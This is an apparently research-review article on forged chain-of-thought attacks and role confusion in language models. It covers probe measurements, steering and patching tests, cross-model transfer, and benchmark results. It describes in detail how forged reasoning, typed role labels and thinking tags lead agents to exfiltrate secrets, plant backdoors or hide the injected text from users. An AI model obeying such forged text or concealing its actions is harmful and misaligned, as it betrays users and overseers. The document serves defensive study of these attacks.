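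The second prediction test is better designed. It uses ordinary prompt injections, which imitate the user instead of the model's reasoning. Users have no uniform style to add or remove, so Ye and colleagues kept the command fixed and varied the text around it. In the frying-pan example, the same line recommending the pan might follow the label "User:" on one page and "Tool output:" on another.

The researchers wrote 212 such templates. Some included a plain statement of who had written the command, some used message headers from the chat formats of 14 other models, and others varied the spacing and capitals or contained no claim about roles. As in the earlier agent attacks, the command was to upload a file of secrets. The agent ran on gpt-oss-20b. They averaged Userness over only the words of the command, which were identical in every attempt.

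Across 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% in the lowest-Userness group to 70% in the highest. Templates that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. A false label in ordinary text therefore moved the activations in the same direction as a real user tag.

Templates that name the user might score high on Userness but succeed for other reasons. To check this, the researchers fitted a regression that predicted success from both Userness and the role the template claimed. Userness remained a strong predictor. They estimated that, for the same claimed role, a rise of ten percentage points in Userness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026), who were not on the original team, adapted the probes to newer Qwen and Gemma models. They found that Systemness distinguished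 harmless text from successful injections better than from failed ones.

Role readings also predicted failures that involved no attack. Ye and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b 160 prompts in which the system and user messages conflicted, and used the ratio of Systemness to Userness to predict which message the model would obey. The ratio had an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for the length of the text. The AUC is the chance that a measure ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

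### Changing the reading and leaving the text alone

CoTness might predict compliance only because it rises and falls with whatever makes the model comply, without having any influence of its own. Mogford, a professional red-teamer, raised this objection on the discussion forum LessWrong after repeating the main experiments on gpt-oss-20b with one consumer graphics card. The results went in the same direction as the originals, but Mogford points out that a thermometer also predicts who is ill, and cooling the thermometer does not cure them.

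Mogford tested whether CoTness affects a forgery's success by changing CoTness while keeping the text the same. The first method was steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's activations as it processes the text. If the model acts on what the probe measures, a reworded forgery should start to succeed once steering has raised its CoTness. Mogford used 16 harmful requests, each with an original and a reworded forgery. When steering brought both kinds to a CoTness of about 93%, the reworded forgeries succeeded 25% of the time and the originals 75%. CoTness therefore did not seem to cause the forgeries to succeed.

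That conclusion depended on steering being able to change the model's decision. As a positive control, Mogford steered along the difference in activations between successful and failed attacks, which should have changed the outcome if any steering could. Steering the reworded forgeries towards success instead lowered their success rate from 25% to 19%, a difference of one request. Steering the originals towards refusal lowered theirs from 75% to 62%, a difference of two requests. Mogford concluded that the method had failed its control and withdrew the claim.

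Mogford then tried patching, a stronger intervention that replaces a set of activations with those from another run. Replacing the original text's activations with those of the reworded text lowered the attack's success rate from 75% to 25%, but a random disturbance of the same size lowered it just as much. When Mogford replaced only the part of the activations that the role probe reads, and amplified it enough to have an effect, the result was no different from replacing an equally amplified random part. The patching results therefore don't show that role had anything to do with the attack's success.

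Mogford sees two remaining signs that CoTness accompanies a forgery's success without causing it. About 95% of the difference in activations between original and reworded forgeries lay outside the directions that the probe uses. CoTness also stopped predicting success when Mogford analysed the original and reworded forgeries separately.

Neither sign is strong. Two passages with different wording will differ in many ways that don't affect compliance, and the small part of the difference that the probe reads could still be the part that matters. The second sign, on prediction, rests on 16 requests. With a 75% success rate, the original forgeries failed on only four of them, too few to reveal anything but a very close relationship. Another researcher who was replicating the work replied to Mogford that steering can also mislead when it is too weak or when the data behind the direction are poorly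 chosen. But the second sign confirms a weakness in the original analysis, which never showed that CoTness predicts success among forgeries of the same style.

### The case for a causal link without steering

Charles Ye, who posts as charlescye, agreed with much of this. Ye replied that the directions the probes find are "downstream measurements" of the model's internal sense of role, so changing them needn't change that sense. The team got some good steering results early on, but they did not prove robust.

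The reply also defends the causal claim using what economists call an instrumental variable. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether exercise lowers blood pressure but can't make anyone exercise. The researcher can send gym vouchers to randomly chosen people. If they then have lower blood pressure than everyone else, and a voucher can affect blood pressure only by getting people to exercise, exercise must be the cause. In the experiment with 212 templates, the template corresponds to the voucher, role confusion to exercise, and obeying the command to the change in blood pressure.

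The argument depends on the template having no other way to affect the model's decision. charlescye argues that any hidden factor behind both Userness and compliance would have to meet three conditions. It would have to change with real role tags when the words stay the same, because that is what the probe learned to detect. It would also have to be triggered by a false statement about who is speaking and influence whether the model complies. charlescye concludes that anything that meets all three conditions is either the model's sense of role or a component of it.

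The weak point is the word "component". A model might mark some passages as things to do, regardless of who wrote them. Training teaches models to carry out user messages and not tool outputs, so this mark would change with the tags. The label "User:" could trigger it, and it would lead to compliance. The mark meets all three conditions, but a model could have it without ever representing the user as the author of the command. Calling the mark a component of role makes the causal claim easier to defend but less informative. The claim would then be only that words can produce one of the effects of a tag, which is weaker than claiming that the model mistakes one speaker for another.

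The reply concedes that the evidence is weaker for forged reasoning. The rewording plays the role of the voucher there, but it "changes a lot of stuff simultaneously", so it is harder to rule out other ways it could have affected the model's decision. charlescye adds that such a messy comparison needs large differences in CoTness to show a relationship, which may be why prediction failed among forgeries of the same style. The best causal argument for role confusion is therefore about commands that pass for the user's, and it applies to forged reasoning mostly by analogy. The best direct evidence about forged reasoning comes from the edits to single features, because replacing one phrase leaves few other explanations for a change in the model's decision.

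### Whether models act on the role they represent

*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's activations distinguish instructions from data, and whether the model acts on that distinction. This is close to testing whether models mark text as something to be done. In one pair of prompts, the user asks the model either to execute the request "Calculate 24 plus 76" or to summarise a note containing the same words. The experiments used Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and did not involve forged reasoning.

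A probe distinguished instructions from data with an AUC of about 0.92 in both models. This held even when the researchers reversed the link between quotation marks and role after training, which would make a probe relying on punctuation fail. A classifier given only surface features such as length and punctuation scored 0.51.

To see whether the model used the distinction, Yu and colleagues computed a role direction, the average difference between activations for instructions and for data. They took pairs of requests that needed different tools, one asking for the weather and the other for a sum, and copied only the part of the activation along the role direction from one to the other. In Qwen, this never changed the model's choice at layers 8 to 16. At layers 18 to 22 it changed the choice in 82–98% of pairs, while copying everything except that part changed it in 4–7%. The model's activations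 contained the role at earlier layers than those where edits along the role direction had much effect on its choice.

The large effect at the later layers is weaker evidence about role than it appears. Both requests in a pair had the same role, since both were genuine user instructions. If the direction encoded only role, copying it from one request to the other should have had no effect. By those layers, it must also have encoded information about which tool to use. Yu and colleagues therefore describe the test as measuring sensitivity to the direction rather than to role alone.

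Their tests on attacks are more relevant to the dispute over role confusion. They pushed activations back along the role direction whenever these exceeded the normal level for harmless prompts. This reduced the success rate of simple artificial injections on Qwen from 46% to 26%. They then ran 240 attacks in the Slack workspace of AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which agents encounter injected commands.

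| Direction used for the edit | Success on Qwen-2.5-7B | Success on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 34.6% | 32.5% |
| Role direction | 33.8% | 31.6% |
| Random direction | 34.2% | 32.1% |
| Direction fitted to attack outcomes | 21.2% | 19.5% |

Editing the role direction did no better than chance. The direction that worked came from comparing runs in which the agent followed the injected command with runs in which it resisted. The role direction still predicted outcomes in AgentDojo, separating hijacked runs from resisted ones with an AUC of 0.73 at the layer the researchers edited in Qwen and 0.84 at a later layer. Like Mogford's thermometer, it tracked the outcome of these attacks without controlling it, and this time the experiment had a working positive control.

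Ye's distinction between a measurement and its cause would also account for this result, since the model's true internal representation of role might lie in another direction. But if no edit along a measured role direction can count as evidence against role confusion, such experiments can only support it. The result is at least evidence that defences can't rely on correcting a model's role reading to correct its behaviour.

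*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) describes a similar gap in Qwen3-4B. Probes at early layers could detect whether the input contained an attack, but interventions before layer 19 had a negligible effect on compliance.

*CounterSteer* (2026), a study of steering as a defence against injected commands, has the clearest positive result for a role direction. On gpt-oss-20b, steering along the user-role direction changed how often attacks succeeded. Mogford's steering is therefore less likely to have failed because role directions have no influence in this model. The set-up may have been the cause, or the reasoning role may work differently from the user role.

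On Qwen3-30B, the same kind of steering at a matched strength had no effect on success, although steering along a direction fitted to the model's behaviour did have an effect. *CounterSteer* therefore describes the role reading as a "model-specific correlate". If the reasoning role also varies between models, a forgery could succeed on two models for different reasons, and evidence from gpt-oss-20b would not show why it succeeds on another model.

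## How far the effect has been shown to transfer between models

Most of the evidence so far comes from OpenAI's models, including all six in the main CoT Forgery study. The detailed measurements of CoTness come from gpt-oss-20b alone. Researchers have also tried forged reasoning on other developers' models, but most experiments test only one or two of the three ways an attack can transfer.

### Three kinds of transfer

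A second company might run a similar cooking assistant on another developer's model. If the umbrella notes that got the first assistant to give a weather forecast also work on the second, the text has transferred. If those notes fail but new ones written to imitate the second model's reasoning succeed, the method has transferred. The mechanism has transferred if both assistants give the forecast for the same internal reason, for instance because both models process the notes as their own reasoning.

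If the text of an attack transfers, an attacker can put one doctored page on the web and compromise agents built on many different models. If only the method transfers, the attacker has to know which model to imitate. The mechanism matters most to defenders, because a fix for role confusion in one model will help another only if role confusion is the problem there too. Transfer of the text or the method doesn't prove that it is, since the same text can work on two models for different reasons.

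### Forged reasoning on models from other developers

Ye and colleagues used only OpenAI models in their main study so that the benchmarks, reasoning settings and tools would match. They also wanted models that had strong safety results and were known to reason about safety in their chains of thought. OpenAI had trained at least three of the six models (the gpt-oss models and o4-mini) with deliberative alignment. The main study therefore shows that the method transfers between one company's models, which is weaker evidence of broad transfer than six successes on unrelated models would be.

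An appendix adds three models from Chinese developers. The attack succeeded 92% of the time on GLM-4.6 from Z.ai, 84% on Kimi-K2-Instruct from Moonshot AI and 74% on MiniMax-M2 from MiniMax. Ye and colleagues conclude that the weakness is not specific to one provider.

These rates are about as high as those for gpt-oss, but the appendix doesn't give the share of requests that the three models answered without the forgery. OpenAI's models answered almost none of these plain requests, so nearly every success could be attributed to the forgery. Other models refuse less often. DeepSeek-R1, for example, refused only about 20% of the plain requests in the H-CoT study. If GLM-4.6 would have answered 60% of the requests without the forgery, the forgery added 32 percentage points, and if it would have answered none, the forgery added 92. The appendix also has no results for reworded forgeries on these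 models, so it doesn't show whether the style of the text mattered.

The appendix says the attack needed no modification for the new models. In the main study, the model that wrote the forgeries worked from samples of the target's reasoning, but Ye and colleagues noticed that several model families reason in a similar style, so one set of samples served for most of them. The three results are best read as showing that the method transfers with little adaptation. They don't show that a forgery written for one model works word for word on another.

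A public competition tested more models under looser conditions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents through the emails, files and web pages the agents read. The 13 models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Alibaba and several other developers. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and did not mention it in its reply to the user.

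The researchers sorted the attacks into 27 strategies. "Fake Chain of Thought" had the highest success rate, 4.3% of 13,878 entries, and was one of the leading strategies against OpenAI's models, against Claude and against the open models. This is the widest evidence that the method transfers, but it can't show how much the fake reasoning contributed, because an average entry combined about four strategies and the next two strategies had similar success rates, 4.1% and 4.0%. The low rates also aren't comparable with those of Ye and colleagues, because the participants were experimenting and most of their attempts failed.

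Dziemian and colleagues then tested whether the attack text itself transfers by running 2,679 successful attacks of all kinds, unchanged, on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that used fake reasoning succeeded 27% of the time, compared with around 30% for the three best strategies. The researchers suggest that fake reasoning may have transferred slightly less well because models expect different reasoning formats. The re-runs included the model that each attack had originally succeeded against, so the rate of transfer to other models is probably lower than 27%.

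Across all strategies, transfer depended heavily on the source and target models. Attacks that had worked against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44–81% of the time on the others. None of the attacks that had worked against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5.

### Success on models that don't reason first

The result for Kimi-K2-Instruct raises a problem for the role-confusion account, because this model doesn't write a separate chain of thought before it answers and so has no reasoning role that a forgery could be mistaken for. Moonshot AI's announcement page, *Kimi K2*, describes it as "a reflex-grade model without long thinking", and the technical report of the same name, *Kimi K2* (2025), compares it with other "non-thinking" models. The attack still succeeded on it 84% of the time, more often than on MiniMax-M2, which does reason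 first.

Role confusion could still be at work, but with a different role. A model without a reasoning role does any working-out in its visible answer, so it might mistake the forged notes for something it had already said. The attack would then work because the model trusts its own output in general. But Kimi-K2-Instruct may also have accepted the invented rule on its merits, or it might have answered many of the requests without any forgery. Running the bare requests and the reworded forgeries on this model would help distinguish these explanations.

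GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2 can both reason before answering, so they could have mistaken the forgery for their own chain of thought. But for now, a high success rate on these models is not enough to show that they did, because the attack also succeeded 84% of the time on a model that can't make that mistake.

The competition has a milder version of the same problem. Dziemian and colleagues switched off reasoning on every model that allowed it, except Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, and fake reasoning was still the most successful strategy. Some of the other models can reason when the setting is on, so they may have learned to rely on text that looks like reasoning and still rely on it when the setting is off. The researchers say it is unclear whether the strategy would work as well with reasoning on. Their one relevant comparison covers all strategies together. The re-run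 attacks succeeded 35% of the time on the version of Kimi K2 that doesn't reason and 30% on the version that does.

Forged reasoning can also succeed through its content. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) describes a related attack on agents in which reworded forgeries succeeded 98–100% of the time on GPT models, including GPT-4o, which has no separate reasoning stage. They succeeded only 44% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. The paper's explanation is that the reworded text only implied its point, and the stronger models were better at working out the implication. In the experiments by Ye and colleagues, by contrast, rewording made most forgeries fail. Attacks that use forged reasoning can therefore depend on different abilities in the model.

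### One model's reasoning tried on another

If models recognise reasoning by its style, a forgery in the target's own style should work better than one in another model's style. Illendula, Livingston and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin tested this in *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026), using two large open models, MiniMax-M2.5 with 230 billion parameters and GLM-5.2 with 750 billion.

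Each model ran as an agent on an isolated test network and was asked to summarise a business document. The document contained hidden text meant to make the model carry out one of two attacks. The first, which took a single critical step, was to open a remote connection through which an outsider could read secret files. The second, which took several steps, was to add a backdoor to a software project and upload the altered version.

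The researchers tested hidden text in three voices. The user-voice version presented the goal as instructions for a security exercise. The own-voice version was reasoning that the target model had produced when openly asked to carry out the same exercise, and the other-voice version was the other model's reasoning about it. They tried each version with and without typed thinking tags around it, 50 times per combination, for a total of 1,200 runs. They read every transcript and counted a run as a success only if the agent completed the whole task.

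In the table, the first figure in each cell is the success rate with typed tags, and the second is the rate without them.

| Target and goal | Own voice | Other model's voice | User voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5, remote connection | 42% / 8% | 20% / 6% | 0% / 0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, backdoor | 50% / 10% | 14% / 2% | 0% / 0% |
| GLM-5.2, remote connection | 16% / 2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| GLM-5.2, backdoor | 0% / 0% | 2% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

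The method transferred to both models, though only weakly to GLM-5.2. The text itself transferred mostly in one direction. GLM-5.2's reasoning worked on MiniMax-M2.5 at least as well as on GLM-5.2 itself, while MiniMax-M2.5's reasoning succeeded only once in 200 runs on GLM-5.2. In the competition, too, attacks from resistant models worked on weaker ones, but rarely the other way round. GLM-5.2's resistance to attack may partly explain the difference, since even its own reasoning never got it to plant the backdoor.

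The model's own voice had a clear advantage on MiniMax-M2.5 with tags, but the cause is unknown. The own-voice text contained the model's own plan for the task as well as its style, and Illendula and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two. A model might find its own plan easier to carry out. That would fit with the advantage being larger for the multi-step backdoor than for the remote connection. Separating style from plan would require rewriting each model's plan in the other's voice. Napa and colleagues had earlier found that models detect changes to their own reasoning no better than changes to another model's, which is a further reason not to assume that MiniMax-M2.5 recognised its own style.

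Illendula and colleagues also recorded whether the agent's final reply mentioned the hidden text, whether or not the attack had worked. Agents omitted user-voice text in at most 18% of runs, but omitted reasoning-style text much more often. Tags made the biggest difference when GLM-5.2 read MiniMax-M2.5's reasoning in the remote-connection test, where the agent omitted the text in 92% of runs with tags and 22% without.

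Both models mentioned GLM-5.2's reasoning less often than MiniMax-M2.5's, for both goals and with or without tags. This pattern doesn't fit the explanation that the agents stayed silent because they took the text for their own thoughts. If they had, MiniMax-M2.5 should have mentioned its own reasoning less often than GLM-5.2's. Something in the GLM-5.2 text apparently made it less conspicuous to both models.

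### Why tags mattered more in the Texas experiment

Adding typed tags to own-voice text made it about five times as successful on MiniMax-M2.5. But Ye and colleagues' forgeries worked without thinking tags, and CoTness hardly changed when they removed or replaced the role tags in the gardening conversation.

However, the two experiments changed different kinds of tag. The gardening conversation used the real tags that software adds, while the Texas experiment used imitations typed into a document, which an outsider can control just as they can control style. Ye and colleagues had already found that a typed "User:" can change how a model reads the command after it, and a typed thinking tag may work the same way. The Texas result is therefore compatible with the broad form of role confusion, in which models rely on any cue that an outsider can supply. It fits less well with the narrower claim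 that the effect comes mainly from writing style.

Illendula and colleagues favour the style-based account and suggest that models recognise deliberation "by texture rather than by markers". Their table only partly supports this. Tags around user-voice text had no effect, so the reasoning style was necessary. But without tags, reasoning-style text never succeeded more than 10% of the time, and the model's own voice had only a small advantage on MiniMax-M2.5, with four successes against three for one goal and five against one for the other. The large effects appeared only when the style and the tag were combined.

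The two studies' results may differ partly because of the forgeries they used. Ye and colleagues used forgeries that exaggerated the typical markers of reasoning, while the Texas team used genuine reasoning, which may have needed a tag to make up for its weaker markers. The studies also used different models. If MiniMax-M2.5's reasoning is more like ordinary prose than OpenAI's, its style would be a less reliable sign of who wrote it, and a tag would add more information. Researchers could test this by using role probes to compare the CoTness of the same text with and without tags.

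Another possible cause is that software for running open models sometimes converts a typed tag into the real special token. If that happened in the Texas experiment, the model received a genuine label, and its response to tags would be unsurprising. No single cause is likely to explain every case, though, because in the team's other experiment typed tags more than tripled success on one model and made no clear difference on another.

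### Text placed in the real reasoning slot

The strongest figures for transfer of the text come from prefilled reasoning. Poorghaffar Aghdam, Yıldırım and Sav (2026), in *BRAINWASHEDLLM*, used an altered version of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write chains of thought in favour of answering harmful requests. They placed these in the reasoning slots of four larger open models, without using feedback from those models to improve the text. Each target had five tries at each request, and the attack counted as successful if at least one answer was judged harmful by two separate classifiers.

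| Target | Developer | Plain request | Prefilled reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | 20% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek | 48% | 90% |
| Magistral-Small-2506 | Mistral | 22% | 98% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Google | 24% | 74% |

In this study, the open target models answered between a fifth and a half of the plain requests within five tries, which is why the missing baselines for GLM-4.6, Kimi-K2-Instruct and MiniMax-M2 matter. The prefilled text still made a large difference on every target. Two targets belong to the same Qwen family as the model that wrote the text, but the success rate was highest on Magistral, which doesn't, so transfer did not require a close family relationship. The largest targets had about 32 billion parameters, and Poorghaffar Aghdam and colleagues excluded models such as OpenAI's o-series, whose interfaces don't let outsiders write in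 the reasoning slot.

These results are weaker evidence for role confusion than their size suggests, because the tag and the style always agreed in marking the text as reasoning. The study therefore supports the premise that models trust text they take for their own reasoning, but it provides no evidence about how they identify that text.

The prefilled text also replaced the opening of the model's reasoning, where the model would often have decided to refuse. Some of the increase may come from losing that opportunity, whatever the text's style. Poorghaffar Aghdam and colleagues attribute the effect to consistency, since training rewards a model for reaching answers that follow from its reasoning. That explanation doesn't require the model to be mistaken about who wrote the text.

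The same study also tested H-CoT for comparison, which is closer to forged reasoning because it puts imitation reasoning in the user's message. H-CoT succeeded within five tries on 90–98% of requests across the four models. It builds its text from reasoning collected from the target, so these results show only that the method transfers. The researchers used a different set of requests for H-CoT, so the plain-request rates in the table can't serve as its baselines. Zhao and colleagues' earlier H-CoT results were lower and varied much more.

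### Whether the same cause is at work

Success rates alone don't show whether the mechanism transfers. The best behavioural evidence is that rewording the forgeries sharply reduced success on all six OpenAI models, so style mattered in each of them. Ye and colleagues didn't run that test on models from other developers, but they examined the internals of two of those models.

The researchers trained role probes on four open models (the two gpt-oss models, Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B). They then took the user messages from 200 real conversations and had each model write its own replies, so that each would use its natural style. They measured how the model represented each part of the conversation with the correct tags, and again with everything inside tool tags. If tags determined which role the model assigned to the text, Userness and Assistantness should have fallen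 to almost zero inside tool tags.

| Model | Userness of user text, correct tags | Userness, tool tags | Assistantness of assistant text, correct tags | Assistantness, tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 96.8% | 85.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 92.7% | 90.4% |

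The scores fell only slightly. Toolness, which should have risen to nearly 100%, never reached 20%. The pattern held from early to late layers, and the probes still identified the original roles well when the researchers removed all the tags. Two models from other developers therefore appear to share the tendency to infer roles from something other than the tags.

However, the table has no column for CoTness. The probes measured user style and assistant style, while CoT Forgery depends on reasoning style. This omission may be connected with Ye and colleagues' earlier observation that reasoning is less often cleanly separable from the other roles. If a linear probe can't find a distinct reasoning role in a model, the model's CoTness can't be measured reliably. The model might represent the role in a more complicated way, or it might not keep the role separate at all. If it doesn't keep the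 role separate, forged reasoning could still work, but not by moving text from one clearly marked role into another.

All four models kept treating text in their own answering style as their own output, even inside tool tags. If Kimi-K2-Instruct does the same, it could trust a forgery by mistaking it for one of its earlier answers. But forged reasoning is not written like an answer, and gpt-oss-20b, at least, easily distinguishes the two styles.

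Models that read a text the same way can still behave differently, as gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B did in *CounterSteer*. The link between CoTness and the success of forged reasoning has been shown only in gpt-oss-20b. So far, there is good evidence that the method transfers between models from different developers, mixed evidence that the text does, and almost no direct evidence that the mechanism does.

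### Resistance in current closed models

An attack that transferred between models in 2025 may not work on their successors. In June 2026, Ye and colleagues wrote that the leading closed models "(mostly)" resist CoT Forgery. They had predicted this in their paper, expecting safety training to teach models to flag the attack without changing how the models perceive roles. They think the newer models resist by treating reasoning that doesn't sound like their own as suspicious, not by checking where the text came from.

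The statement is brief and includes no model names or success rates, so it doesn't show how often the attack still works. It also doesn't show whether the models would also resist forgeries revised to defeat them. The original tests used only single attempts, without such revisions.

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, would be a natural place for such figures. The figures would need to be broken down by strategy, because an overall score for prompt injection can hide differences between strategies. In the competition, the success rates on the three Claude models were only 0.5–1.3%, yet fake reasoning was among the most successful strategies against them.

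Resistance varies widely among open models. In the Texas experiment, forgeries in MiniMax-M2.5's own reasoning style succeeded in up to half of the runs, while GLM-5.2 resisted in most conditions. It is unclear whether Z.ai has largely fixed the weakness since GLM-4.6, where the attack succeeded 92% of the time, because the two GLM models were tested differently. The earlier test involved asking a chat model for harmful information, and the later one involved asking an agent to complete an attack from inside a document. Running the same forgeries on both models would show whether GLM-5.2 is more resistant.

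## Why different models might share the weakness

The same method of forging reasoning worked on models from OpenAI, Z.ai, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. These companies train their models separately, so the weakness probably comes from something common to how developers build reasoning models. One of the four main candidates concerns pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, most of it from the web, before developers teach it to hold conversations.

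| Explanation | Source of the weakness | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary trust | A reasoning role is useless unless the model acts on its contents | Every reasoning model acts on text that it takes for its own reasoning |
| Similar styles | Different companies' models write their reasoning in much the same way | A forgery works best on models whose reasoning it resembles |
| Agreeing cues | Style and tag nearly always indicate the same role in training | Models do well in normal use and fail when the cues conflict, and models differ in which cue wins |
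| Pretraining habits | Models learn to infer who is speaking from the text before they learn about role tags | The habit exists before chat training, which only partly changes it |

More than one of these can be true, because they explain different parts of the attack.

### Trust in the reasoning role

Ye and colleagues argue that the reasoning role exists to be trusted, so a developer can't remove that trust without losing the benefit of reasoning. The high success rates of attacks that prefill a model's reasoning are consistent with this argument.

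However, a model could trust its reasoning completely and still be safe from forgeries if it identified that reasoning by the tag. A model's need to trust its own reasoning explains why mistaking a forgery for reasoning does so much damage, but not why models make the mistake. It also can't explain why the attack worked on Kimi-K2-Instruct, which has no reasoning role to trust.

charlescye suspects that heavy training against attacks makes models rely less on their own reasoning. The anecdotal evidence is that models that detect tampering with their earlier messages also seem to resist prompt injection better.

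### Similar reasoning styles

If several models reason in the same style, an attacker who imitates one of them imitates the others too. Ye and colleagues used a single set of style samples for most of their target models, which suggests that those models reason in similar styles, but they mention the similarity only in a footnote and don't measure it.

Different models might share the weakness for several reasons. Developers train reasoning models with similar methods on similar problems. Some also use distillation, training one model on another's output. charlescye points to the growing number of conversations with language models in the training data for new models. A model could pick up another model's habits this way without its developer intending it.

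Similar styles can't fully explain transfer, because if they did, attacks would transfer about equally well in both directions between two models. In the Texas experiment, GLM-5.2's reasoning worked on MiniMax-M2.5, but MiniMax-M2.5's reasoning almost never worked on GLM-5.2. How well the target resisted attacks in general seems to have mattered more than how similar the two styles were.

The reasoning of OpenAI's models may have been unusually easy to imitate because of deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to handle many kinds of sensitive requests with the same routine. The model considers the request, recalls a safety rule and decides whether to comply. A routine is easier to copy than less structured reasoning, and this one ends in the decision that an attacker wants to forge.

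The routine may also make style a better clue to the model that a piece of text is its own reasoning. If some phrases appear constantly in its reasoning and rarely anywhere else, they identify it almost as reliably as the tag does. That would help explain why replacing one two-word phrase made forgeries much less successful.

This account is plausible but untested, because the main study has no comparison with models that don't reason about safety. The high success rates on the three Chinese models suggest that the attack doesn't depend on OpenAI's particular training, although those tests had no baselines.

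### Two cues that agree throughout training

Style and tag could both tell a model which text is its own reasoning. A simple calculation shows why training may not settle which of them it uses. Suppose the model gives each passage a score for "this is my reasoning":

score = *a* × style + *b* × tag

Style is +1 if the passage reads like reasoning and −1 if it doesn't. Tag is +1 if the tag marks the passage as reasoning and −1 if it marks it as something else. The model learns the weights *a* and *b*. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a probability. The table compares a model that relies mostly on style with one that relies mostly on the tag.

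| Passage | Style | Tag | Mostly style (*a* = 3, *b* = 1) | Mostly tag (*a* = 1, *b* = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real reasoning | +1 | +1 | Score 4, probability 0.98 | Score 4, probability 0.98 |
| Ordinary user message | −1 | −1 | Score −4, probability 0.02 | Score −4, probability 0.02 |
| Forged reasoning in a user message | +1 | −1 | Score 2, probability 0.88 | Score −2, probability 0.12 |

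If the training data contains only the first two kinds of passage, both models perform equally well, and no test on similar data could tell them apart, because they behave differently only on the forgery.

More training of the same kind wouldn't help. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts each weight according to the size of the error and the value of that weight's cue. When the two cues always have the same value, both weights change by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. A model that starts with *a* = 2 and *b* = 0 will have *a* = 3 and *b* = 1 by the time real reasoning scores 4. A model that starts with the weights the other way round will rely mostly on the tag. In this simple case, which cue the model relies on more depends entirely on what it had learned before.

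Training examples in which style and tag conflict would favour reliance on the tag. The usual training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. For an ordinary passage, the penalty is 0.02 whether the model relies on style or on the tag. For the forgery, it is 2.13 for the model that relies on style and 0.13 for the one that relies on the tag.

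Real models have many more cues, but the same ambiguity exists in a working transformer, the standard design for language models. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman and colleagues (2026) built a two-layer transformer that can identify the previous speaker by content, by the latest role label after a real or imitation marker, or by the latest role label after a real marker only. The last two rules give identical results on every conversation without imitation markers.

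The secure rule is therefore simple enough for a tiny model to carry out, so large models probably don't fail because they lack capacity. The construction doesn't show which rule a model would learn in training.

### A shortcut behind a shortcut

Wang and colleagues found that real models used cues that happened to agree with the role. After they added swapped examples to stop their Llama model from using the kind of task as a cue, its resistance to one set of attacks rose from 33% to 96%.

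The researchers then put a few harmless general instructions, such as "You are an AI assistant", at the start of the system message, before the real task. The model's success rate fell below 50% on a password-checking test where it had been perfect. The same sentences did much less damage when placed after the task. The model had apparently learned to give special authority to whatever came first. When a harmless sentence came first, the model gave the real task and the user's attack equal authority.

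To check that distance from the start was responsible, Wang and colleagues moved the task further away without adding any meaning, once with blank tokens and once by changing only the position numbers that the model receives with each token. Both changes made the model less likely to treat the task as an instruction.

The agreeing-cues explanation predicts this. In the training data, the system's task always came first, so its position identified it as reliably as its tag did. Ye and colleagues found that untagged text at the start of a conversation scores close to 100% on Systemness, which suggests that gpt-oss-20b learned something similar in its ordinary training.

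### What happens when the cues conflict

Edelman and colleagues tested recent closed models with role spoofing, in which text inside a tool result imitates the user. The text made it look as if the tool's message had ended and the user had sent a new request. It included typed imitations of the special markers, but the software encoded these as ordinary text, so a model that relied on real markers would still have treated the text as part of the tool result.

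A model may refuse a planted task because it would refuse that task from anyone. To control for this, the researchers had the real user ask for the same tasks. They used more than a hundred random pairs of tasks per model from AgentDojo's simulated workspace.

| Model | Done when the user asked | Done when planted in a tool result | Planted rate as a share of the user's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96% |
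| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 104% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96% |

Four of the six models carried out the planted request about as often as the user's own. The figure above 100% for Claude Opus 5 is within the margin of error. Without the control, the low rates in the first column, such as the planted rate of 30% on Claude Opus 5, would look like fairly good resistance.

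The tools in these tests passed on every character unchanged, which gave the attacker an advantage. Under AgentDojo's normal setting, which alters some characters in tool results, the attack failed on Claude Opus 5 but still worked 87% as often as a real request on GPT-5.4. With JSON, another common format that alters some characters, the attack worked 84% as often as a real request on Claude Opus 5 and 83% as often on GPT-5.4.

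They also built a simpler set of tests in which the user's task and the planted one came from the same pool of everyday jobs, such as forwarding an email. Every model handled more than 95% of these jobs correctly without an attack. Under attack, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash carried out the planted job at least 98% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 72.5% of the time.

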